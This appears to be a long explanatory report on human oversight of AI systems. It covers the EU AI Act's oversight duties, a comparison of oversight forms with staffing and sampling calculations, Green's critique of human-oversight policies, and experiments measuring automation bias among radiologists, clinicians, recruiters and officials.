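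The third criticism is that a breach would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind. A reviewer might sign off on a wrong decision because of automation bias, ignorance of the rules or an ordinary slip, so one decision rarely proves anything. Investigators could rerun the review as an experiment, but that would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the agency told its reviewers and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention. The logs could help, unless the agency has deleted them before the dispute begins.

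Proof is even harder when people disagree about the right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow, a provider sets its own fairness test for recruitment software that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software shortlists three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test.

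The recruiter might approve the shortlist anyway. She could reasonably point out that choosing one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the numbers are too small to show much. EU discrimination law doesn't settle the matter by percentage either, since courts have relied more on context than on statistics. Without an agreed answer, an authority would struggle to establish whether she used her judgement or just deferred to the software.

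This problem is much smaller in the benefits office. If the software counts a one-off payment as monthly income, anyone with the documents can show the error. The agency could also test its clerks on files whose correct outcome it already knows. The criticism is strongest for hiring, essay marking and other judgements on which competent people differ.

### Effective oversight and the missing standard

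Laux and Ruschemeier reply to their own first criticism by arguing that Article 14(1), which requires that people can oversee the system effectively, sets the standard for the rest of the article. A provider that never finds out whether its warning works has not met that standard. If awareness of automation bias proves insufficient, they conclude, the provider must take proportionate measures that research has shown to reduce the bias.

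This is a sensible reading, but the wording also allows a narrower one. Article 14(1) requires a design that makes effective oversight possible. A provider whose screen makes every error easy to find could argue that it has complied, even if overworked clerks never check for errors. The Court of Justice is unlikely to settle the point soon, since the duty does not apply until December 2027.

Harmonised standards could supply the detail that Article 14 lacks. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard on oversight to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with the evidence. The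 standard might include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for bias could be the best method, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system, given the cost.

A checklist would make enforcement easier, because an authority could check whether the provider had followed it without deciding whether a particular clerk was biased. But a provider could complete every item and still sell a system whose users approve everything. A standard addressed only to providers would also not change the agency's staffing, which is why Laux and Ruschemeier would ideally apply it to deployers too.

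The standards, which the Commission requested in May 2023, are late. Laux and Ruschemeier found in 2025 that no harmonised standard yet included suggestions for raising awareness of automation bias. When the postponement took effect in July 2026, White & Case described many of the standards and guidelines as still in development. Providers should check the Official Journal for a standard on oversight before they rely on the presumption for Article 14.

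The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains Article 14, but authorities in other countries need not follow it. The Commission is also due to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, as the amended Act requires.

### Where religious uses fall

Annex III does not list religion among its high-risk areas. Prayer apps and programs that draft sermons are not high-risk as such, because they have no listed purpose and do not protect anyone's physical safety. A church that uses them does not have to appoint a trained overseer under Article 26. Separate transparency rules cover chatbots and some published AI-written texts. The weakened literacy duty also applies to a church whose minister drafts sermons with AI, because that is professional use. A believer who uses a prayer app at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal,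 non-professional use.

Adding a feature can change a system's classification. If a prayer app analyses the user's voice for signs of grief and chooses a psalm to match, it is using emotion recognition, which Annex III lists among its biometric uses. An app that responds only to typed words would not fall under that entry, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

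Religious bodies are more likely to come under the high-risk rules through their ordinary administration. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, quote the entry on recruitment, which includes software meant to "analyse and filter job applications" or evaluate candidates. Whether the entry applies depends on the software's purpose, not the kind of employer. A diocese that used such software to rank applicants for a youth worker's job would need a competent overseer with the authority to reject the ranking.

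The entry applies less clearly to choosing candidates for ordination. It also covers the "selection" of people, but it is listed under employment, and in some countries clergy hold an office rather than an employment contract. A diocese that wanted to rank these candidates with software would be safer treating the system as high-risk.

A small parish could also take on more duties than it expects. If it asks a general-purpose chatbot to make a shortlist from ten CVs, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose that the maker may never have intended. The parish may then count as the provider of a high-risk system, with the design duties in Article 14 as well as the deployer's duties, and it would have little chance of meeting them. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, found that even companies building recruitment tools on another firm's model may struggle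 to get the technical information they need to show compliance.

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations and What Enterprises Must Do*, a guide from a compliance company, lists admissions scoring and student assessment among the high-risk uses. A church school that grades essays with software therefore falls under the same rules as a state school, even if the essay is about the Book of Job. A Sunday school quiz is harder to classify because it usually doesn't lead to a qualification or determine admission.

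The church charity's hardship fund faces strict limits under Article 22 of the GDPR, but it probably falls outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The welfare entry covers essential public benefits provided by authorities or on their behalf, whereas the church finances and runs this fund itself. If the charity assessed applications for state housing aid under a government contract, its software could be high-risk.

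## Choosing a form of oversight

An organisation that needs or wants a person to oversee an AI system has to decide what that person will do. The overseer could approve every output, watch the system and step in, judge cases independently, audit a sample afterwards or hear appeals. Managers also have to decide whether to use the system at all. These forms of oversight catch different errors at different times, so many organisations will need more than one.

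### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

The usual labels describe where a person stands in relation to an automated process. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), gives typical definitions. A person is "in the loop" if nothing happens until she acts, like a doctor who makes the final diagnosis after software has suggested several. She is "on the loop" if the system runs by itself while she supervises and can take over. The framework also calls this "over the loop" and gives the example of a driver who changes a navigation system's route during the trip. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can override the system, as when a shop's website recommends products.

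Baum and Laux want to replace these spatial metaphors with a question about cause. They call a person's role constitutive if a decision can't take effect without her, as with a compulsory sign-off, and corrective if she can only step in to change or stop it, as with a veto. A rough test is to suppose she goes on holiday and nobody covers for her. If the refusal letters wait for her return, her role is constitutive, and if they go out as usual, it is at most corrective.

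The same system can have different forms of oversight for different decisions. Suppose benefits software pays successful claims by itself, but a clerk must sign each refusal. She is in the loop for refusals and, if she can also halt payments, on the loop for payments.

Baum and Laux conclude that approving outputs is not in itself oversight, because the approver is part of the process she would have to oversee. This is surprising, since most people would probably call a clerk who reads every file carefully an overseer. But a clerk who signs refusals all day is badly placed to notice a fault that the refusals share, and Baum and Laux sensibly suggest that someone outside the daily work should review the overall pattern.

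### What each form can catch

Requiring a person to approve every output allows them to catch errors before anyone is affected, as long as the error is visible in the individual file. This form of oversight is poor at catching errors that only show across files. For example, a clerk may find each of thirty refusals plausible and never learn that all thirty claimants had recently changed jobs. It also fails when there are too many files to read in the time available.

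A supervisor who monitors the system has the opposite strengths. She can see that refusals have doubled since Monday and stop the letters from going out, but she will rarely notice a single wrong refusal on a dashboard. She also has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong and have enough time to act when something does.

Independent judgement means that the person reaches her own view before she sees the system's output, or works beside the system without seeing it. This is the best protection against errors of omission, because she isn't waiting for the software to flag anything. The EDPS describes a similar choice when two people check a case. If they work in sequence, the second can reflect on what the first decided, whereas if they work in parallel, neither influences the other. The main drawback is that the organisation must pay for the human work that the software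 was probably meant to save. The two judgements can also be less independent than they seem. If the tax office has recorded the wrong income, the clerk and the software may both rely on that record and reach the same wrong answer.

An overseer's independence can also weaken over time. Baum and Laux give the example of a hospital doctor who oversees an early-warning system for intensive care. After long use, her own sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions. She can still overrule an alert, but her judgment is less independent of the system.

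An auditor who reads a sample of past decisions can take her time and look for patterns. She can tell the agency how often the software is wrong and which claimants it treats badly. Her findings mostly help future claimants, because the decisions in her sample have already taken effect and nobody has reviewed the rest.

Appeals bring in information that no file contains, such as a claimant's explanation that the payment in March was a redundancy settlement. But people appeal only if they know that something is wrong and have the time and confidence to object, and nobody appeals against an overpayment. Appeals therefore give an agency a skewed picture of its errors, although a cluster of similar complaints is still a useful warning.

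Deciding whether to use a system comes before the other forms of oversight. Only this form can prevent errors built into the software's purpose, though it cannot catch an error in a particular claimant's file. An example of an error in purpose is using past arrests to predict who will commit crimes when the arrests partly reflect where police patrolled.

### What the staffing costs

Suppose the benefits software produces 2,000 recommendations a day. If a clerk spends five minutes on each, the office needs about 167 hours of review a day. At 30 seconds each, it needs about 17. If one person can read carefully for six hours a day, the office needs 28 reviewers at the slower pace and three at the faster one.

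The other forms are harder to cost, so the assumptions in this table are only illustrative.

| Form | Assumption | Reviewer-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | Five minutes each | 167 |
| Approving every output | 30 seconds each | 17 |
| Judging every case independently | Ten minutes each | 333 |
| Monitoring | One supervisor for an eight-hour shift | 8 |
| Auditing a sample | 100 files at five minutes each | 8 |
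| Hearing appeals | 20 appeals at an hour each | 20 |
| Deciding whether to use the system | Weeks of work beforehand | None |

An office that receives 2,000 files a day and can afford only three reviewers can have them glance at every file or spend five minutes on each of 200. Suppose 2% of the recommendations are wrong, or 40 a day. If the reviewers choose their 200 files at random, they will come across about four of the errors. If they glance at every file, they will see all 40, so they will catch more if they can spot more than one error in ten at that speed.

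A reviewer can spot a wrong name on a letter in half a minute, but finding a one-off payment that the software counted as monthly income takes longer because it means opening the bank statements. To catch errors of the second kind, the office would do better to review fewer files thoroughly and to select them on specific grounds, such as the decision being a refusal or the software reporting low confidence. Selecting files by low confidence will miss cases where the software is confident but wrong.

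### What a sample of 100 can and cannot reveal

A random sample of 100 from the day's 2,000 files is good at exposing a system that often fails. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, the sample will almost certainly contain at least one error. If 1% are wrong, affecting 20 claimants, the sample will miss all 20 errors about 36% of the time.

A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no errors in 100 files is compatible with an error rate of almost 3%, or nearly 60 wrong outputs that day. If the sample contains five errors, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Combining five clean samples from one week lowers the upper limit to about 0.6%, provided that neither the software nor the mix of claims has changed.

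Small groups are a bigger problem. Suppose people with irregular earnings make up 5% of claimants and the software gets one in five of their cases wrong. A sample of 100 will contain about five of them, and there is roughly a one in three chance that the software got all five right. The auditor could then report that the system works well while it fails a fifth of this group. To detect this, she would have to draw a separate sample of perhaps 100 from the group itself. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and closer checking where risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

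These calculations also assume that the auditor recognises an error when she sees one. If she defers to the software as readily as the clerk does, her finding no errors in a sample may reflect her deference more than the system's accuracy.

### Speed and reversibility

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) suggests choosing the level of human involvement mainly by how likely and how severe the harm would be. For example, nobody needs to approve an online grocer's automated food recommendations, because the customer decides what to buy and a wrong recommendation does little harm. In a footnote, the PDPC adds that organisations may also consider whether the harm is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible at the system's speed. These factors deserve more prominence because they can rule out a form of oversight altogether.

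An appeal works reasonably well for a wrongly stopped benefit if the agency decides quickly and pays the arrears. It does not help someone who has already lost her home because the payments stopped. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out suspects for arrest. A person may review the match at the police station and release the suspect, but by then the arrest has already happened.

Some systems act too fast for a person to approve each action or intervene in the moment, as with orders in high-speed trading or a car's emergency braking. People can still set limits beforehand, such as how sensitive the brakes should be, and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. A minister has until Sunday to read a sermon drafted by software. A chatbot, however, may answer a grieving person within seconds at two in the morning, so effective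 control over that answer has to come from limits set earlier or from a person on call.

Many decisions take effect quickly only because nobody has arranged a delay. Baum and Laux focus on whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however much time has passed. If the benefits office holds refusal letters for a day, a reviewer who reads them that evening can still prevent the harm. Holding payments for a day would be worse, since some claimants need the money at once. An agency can also keep paying an existing benefit until it has heard the appeal, which makes a slow remedy much less damaging.

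Canada's rules for federal agencies base the form of oversight partly on whether a decision's effects can be reversed. Under the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, an agency assigns each system one of four impact levels, ranging from level I, where decisions often have brief and reversible effects, to level IV, where the effects are often irreversible and perpetual. Software may decide by itself at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Duration and reversibility are still factors in the 2026 version of the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which agencies use to determine the level.

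The benefits office could apply the same thinking within a single system. If 400 of its 2,000 recommendations are refusals, reading each refusal for five minutes takes about 33 hours. Auditing 100 of the grants adds about eight hours. The total is about a quarter of the time needed to read everything, and most of it is spent on decisions that could leave someone without money. This plan would let more wrong grants through, which can also hurt people if the agency later demands repayment of money they have already spent.

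### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All of these arrangements assume that people can oversee AI systems effectively. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that this assumption is mostly false. Of these documents, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the software's output, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

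Green finds a different weakness in each approach. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most controversial systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision, and an agency can avoid the restrictions by adding a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if people overrule the outputs they should, and Green reads the experimental evidence as showing that they usually don't. Policies that call for meaningful involvement, including ICO guidance, never define it precisely, and Green argues that the conditions they suggest for reviewers either fail to improve decisions or are extremely hard to achieve.

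His second charge, which follows from this, is that requiring a human lends legitimacy to systems that agencies should not be using. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in such scores and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence and has the influence that worried the court if it does. The court could reply that a score may be one factor among several without settling the outcome. That would not answer its concern about quality, since a judge who cannot tell a good score from a bad one doesn't know how much weight to give it.

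Green also describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The requirement for human investigation let him defend the technology and discipline the staff who used it.

The survey is better evidence of what policies contain than of how common each approach is. Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic literature, and ten of the fourteen that stress discretion concern American risk assessment tools that he chose because they were controversial. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms rests on separate experiments, many of them about risk scores and forecasts. Green also cites one evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of a system's errors, so "cannot" is too strong as a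 general rule. His more careful wording, that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, is enough to support his practical point that an agency should have to show that its reviewers can do the job.

### Institutional oversight

Green proposes moving the main check from the person handling a case to the institution that adopts the system. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify that use in writing. Some uses, including police facial recognition, would be banned however accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task.

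If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can handle most of the task, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. In the two mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. That research would start with laypeople in a laboratory, then move to the officials who would use the system, and monitoring would follow after launch.

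The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

Canada has adopted parts of this approach. Agencies must publish an impact assessment before they deploy a system, and Government of Canada (2025) guidance requires outside experts to review projects at levels II to IV. Under the directive, a department's most senior official must also approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. But neither the reviewers nor the ministers have to ask whether staff can catch the system's mistakes, which is Green's main concern.

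Green's proposal has drawbacks. Small agencies lack the means to run laboratory trials, and he concedes that good public participation is an unsolved problem. Defaulting to human decisions also preserves whatever staff already do badly. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials, so a long approval process may leave some claimants with worse decisions in the meantime.

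A more basic objection is that a claimant needs someone to look at her case, and an institution only approves the system as a whole. A council may approve software after learning that it is 99% accurate. At 2,000 outputs a day, about 20 people would still get a wrong one each day, and the council's approval would not give any of them a hearing.

Green partly answers this objection. He accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics or context, and his scheme keeps people in charge of such decisions. He also says that governments should not simply remove human oversight. But decisions that look routine remain a difficulty. Checking income against a limit needs little discretion until an applicant has received a redundancy payment, and both the agency and the software may miss the exception unless she can explain it to a person.

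Green criticises appeals because they burden people who have already been harmed, take too long and often go to a reviewer who judges algorithms badly. These are good reasons not to rely on appeals to control a system's error rate, but the claimant still has an interest in being heard. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Laux, called institutionalised distrust, that addresses both error control and the claimant's interest. Organisations would have to justify their systems in writing, the people overseeing those systems would rotate, and everyone would keep the right to challenge a decision in court.

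The benefits agency should therefore have to prove that its system works before using it, and still give refused claimants access to a person who can hear their explanation and change the result. If the agency relies on appeals to justify weak software, it leaves the people it has harmed to find the software's errors.

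## What experiments show about people who review AI output

Green's case against relying on human oversight depends on how well reviewers perform, which researchers can measure. Many of the experiments test doctors, because medicine has many cases with known answers and AI products that already give advice on them. Others test recruiters, loan officers and officials. Most find that wrong advice makes reviewers less accurate, but the effect varies greatly in size, and in some experiments reviewers still do much better with the AI than without it.

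### How the experiments work

Researchers give reviewers cases whose correct answers the researchers already know, along with AI advice that is right for some cases and wrong for others. The wrong advice may be a real system's mistakes, or the researchers may plant it. The same reviewers, or a comparable group, also judge the cases without advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software that looks for bulging arteries. The two readings were at least four weeks apart, to make the radiologists less likely to remember the scans. The software raised at least one false alarm in half the cases.

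Suppose the benefits clerk takes such a test with 100 claims, and the software is right about 90 of them. Working alone, she decides 80 of those 90 correctly and seven of the other ten. With the software's advice, she gets 89 of the 90 right but only four of the ten. Her total rises from 87 to 93, so the software makes her better at deciding claims, but she corrects only four of its errors when she could have corrected seven.

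Many experiments leave out the round without advice and compare only right advice with wrong advice. In the clerk's case, that comparison would show a drop from 99% to 40%, although the wrong advice lowered her accuracy only from 70% to 40%. The rest of the gap comes from the right advice, which raised her accuracy from 70% to 99%.

### Doctors reading scans

The best-known medical experiment has this limitation. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

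*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results by level of experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. There was no unaided round, so we can't tell how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

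Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to examine 200 knee MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, one of the ligaments that stabilise the joint. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI advice and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The advice came from real software, and the researchers did not plant errors in it.

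| Cases | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (about 91% of readings) | 88% | 99% |
| Software wrong (about 9% of readings) | 77% | 67% |
| All readings | 87.2% | 96.4% |

The first two rows follow from the researchers' breakdown of the 8,000 readings made with AI. Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by ten percentage points, far less than the gap in the mammography experiment. Right advice helped them in many more cases than wrong advice harmed them.

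The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI to automation bias. In 132 of those 290 errors, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing wrong advice. The share is high partly because the software had eliminated most other errors; without it, clinicians had made about 1,020. The 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' errors, not the rate at which they followed wrong advice. When the software was wrong and clinicians had been right alone, they switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

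Even 132 may be slightly too many. In about 60 readings, clinicians changed from a wrong answer to the right one even though the software's advice was wrong, so they evidently gave somewhat different answers on different days. The same inconsistency may explain some of the changes that the researchers counted as automation bias.

Less specialised clinicians were more likely to be misled by the software, but they also benefited most from it. It misled the general orthopaedic surgeons on an average of 4.5 of the 200 scans, compared with 1.6 for the sports medicine experts. But it also corrected about 36 mistakes for each general surgeon and about four for each expert. The general surgeons' accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5%. Given these results, an employer would probably want the general surgeons to use the software, even though they were the least reliable at catching its errors.

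The software displayed a confidence level with each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on its advice when that level was low. Yet wrong advice misled them most often when the displayed confidence was only 25%. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. These denials, like the pilots' false memories of confirming signs, are a reason to distrust reviewers' own accounts.

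The clinicians had no patients in front of them, looked for only one injury and faced no consequences for mistakes. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company, which is a reason for some caution about the large overall gain.

### Missed problems and false alarms

Wrong advice can be a false alarm or a missed problem, and reviewers may handle the two differently. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested how ten mammogram readers responded to both kinds of error from a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers worked first without the tool and then, six weeks later, with it. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something as suspicious.

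When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median detection rate for those cases fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These were errors of omission, since the readers could see the same image as before. Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer and shorter fixations on those cases, which fits the idea that the readers searched less carefully, but the differences were tiny. Fixations per second fell from 0.47 to 0.44.

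Readers did better with the AI even when it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of these cases with it and 21% without it. This may be because the tool gave the areas it marked a score out of 100, and a score of 10 or 35 could reassure a reader who was already worried about a shadow. In one healthy case with scores in that range, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

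The study was a small pilot, and the AI was wrong in almost half the cases. But its results suggest that an agency could miss failures of oversight if it measures only what happens to flagged cases. Staff might dismiss false alarms competently and still overlook problems the software fails to flag.

Explanations do not reliably help reviewers tell good advice from bad. The Radiological Society of North America described an experiment in which AI advice came with either a "local" explanation, which highlighted parts of the image, or a "global" one, which showed similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations led doctors to trust the AI more quickly whether or not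 it was right.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another experiment, in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations in three rounds: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made the errors plausible and not obvious. The report's main finding was that explanations could make the AI's errors more persuasive, though with only six readers the evidence is suggestive at best.

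### Doctors reading a chatbot's advice

An AI tool for reading scans provides a category or a mark on an image, whereas a chatbot gives advice in sentences, with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether doctors could spot errors in such advice. Its 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference works. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six.

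Three doctors scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence given and the next steps proposed, without knowing which group each participant was in. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unmodified advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The flawed-advice group chose the correct leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the unmodified-advice group.

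These averages probably understate how much flawed advice lowered doctors' scores, because the flawed-advice group received sound advice in three of its six cases. If those doctors did as well as the other group on the three sound cases, they scored only about 62% on the three flawed ones. Consulting the chatbot was also voluntary, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was therefore presumably larger.

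However, the trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show that doctors would have done better without the chatbot. It shows that doctors did better with sound advice than with flawed advice, and that 20 hours of training did not enable them to make up the difference.

An earlier American trial made that comparison and found the opposite problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

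The doctors with access to the model therefore did not benefit from a tool that outperformed them. They may have rejected its good advice, as people with algorithm aversion do. But they also had to write their own prompts, and some researchers blamed poor prompting for the result. The doctors in Pakistan received a finished recommendation, so they could follow it without prompting skill. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both trials. Their mistakes would probably be less frequent, and perhaps harder to spot.

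The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that compared decisions made with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they had been without help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a setting closer to ordinary practice, in which doctors received suggestions while still questioning the patient, and it also reported signs of overreliance. Wrong advice at that stage could influence which questions a doctor asks, so she may never get the information that would have exposed the error.

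### Recruiters, lenders and officials

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, notes that research on automation bias developed in aviation and health care. In both fields, people can usually find out later whether the advice was right. Hiring and lending are harder to study because a reviewer may object to advice as discriminatory even when nobody can say which applicant was best.

In a study presented at a conference, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. Those advised by the fair AI made choices with less gender bias, but their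 own biases still influenced their decisions.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The two descriptions seem to differ but may be compatible. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, a professional who ignored the AI entirely would still agree with it about half the time.

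On that reading, the professionals barely deferred to the AI, so automation bias was not the main problem. They failed as a safeguard because they rejected fair advice about as often as biased advice. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so at least some of them were not looking for discrimination. An employer that wants its recruiters to catch biased recommendations would have to tell them that this is part of the job.

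In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one of the experiments, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person it was about, which the researchers call selective adherence. This effect was about as strong for human advice as for an algorithm's.

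Civil servants did not show selective adherence in the third experiment. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every official in the country had lived through the scandal.

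Comparing an algorithm with a human expert shows whether people treat machines differently. It is less useful for judging oversight, because a clerk who defers equally to software and to senior colleagues would show no extra deference to machines but would still sign the software's mistaken refusals.

The quality of the AI may also change how hard reviewers work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 applications for a software engineering job, with AI recommendations of varying quality. He theorized that people have less reason to make an effort when the AI is good. The recruiters with lower-quality AI did put more effort into the applications and judged them more accurately than those with better AI. *Check the box!*, another experiment on choosing job applicants, found that decision quality depended on how intensively people verified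 the AI's output.

This does not mean that an employer should buy bad software, and people do not necessarily learn to ignore a poor system. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes its authors' experiment, in which participants kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### When a reviewer improves on the machine

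Breast screening also provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations, and two read the highest-risk ones.

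Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms, and it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The final results, from 2026, also showed that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, when many missed cancers would have been found, were no more common with AI.

These results are compatible with the laboratory studies. MASAI tested a whole screening arrangement in which the AI decided how many people read each image, and it did not measure what radiologists did when the software was wrong. The radiologists could have deferred to many of its mistakes and still found more cancers as a group, just as the clinicians in Beijing became more accurate overall.

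A short formula shows when a reviewer improves on the system's own decisions. She helps by correcting wrong outputs and does harm by replacing correct ones. Suppose that the system is right with probability *p*, that she catches and corrects wrong outputs at a detection rate *d*, and that she wrongly rejects correct outputs at a false alarm rate *f*. Their accuracy together is then:

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

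She improves on the system alone if (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *pf*. In the knee experiment, the software was right in about 90.9% of readings, and the clinicians had a detection rate of about 67% and a false alarm rate of about 0.66%. The clinicians and software together were therefore right in 96.4% of readings, which was better than the software alone or the clinicians alone (87.2%).

If the software were right 99% of the time and the clinicians' rates stayed the same, the benefit would almost vanish. In 10,000 readings, they would correct about 67 errors and make about 65 correct diagnoses wrong. Their rates might well get worse, because the remaining errors would probably be the difficult ones and the clinicians would have more reason to trust the software.

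Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments. According to Wilson and colleagues, people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. By that measure, the combination performed better when the AI was no better than the person and worse when the AI was stronger. It also tended to perform worse in tasks that involved making a decision and better in tasks that involved creating something.

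Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The meta-analysis cannot establish this, because it compares people using AI with the better of the two working alone, and a better AI raises that standard. Suppose people score 70% alone, an old AI scores 60%, and the two together score 74%. If a new AI scores 90% and people using it score 85%, the combination now scores lower than the AI alone, but the people affected still get better decisions than before. Dell'Acqua's experiment is more direct evidence for the worry because it compared recruiters using better and worse AI on the same job.

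The meta-analysis still raises a problem for laws that require a reviewer. Agencies often buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff, and adding a person is most likely to reduce accuracy when the software is the better performer. Legislators can reasonably accept lower accuracy so that people get a hearing or an official is responsible for the decision. If their reason is to correct errors, the agency needs evidence that its own reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

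### From scans and scores to written text

Much less is known about people who check AI-written text. The trial in Pakistan comes closest to studying this, because its participants read a chatbot's recommendations. But the graders scored the doctors' own diagnoses, and nobody asked the doctors to mark errors in the chatbot's text the way an editor marks up a draft.

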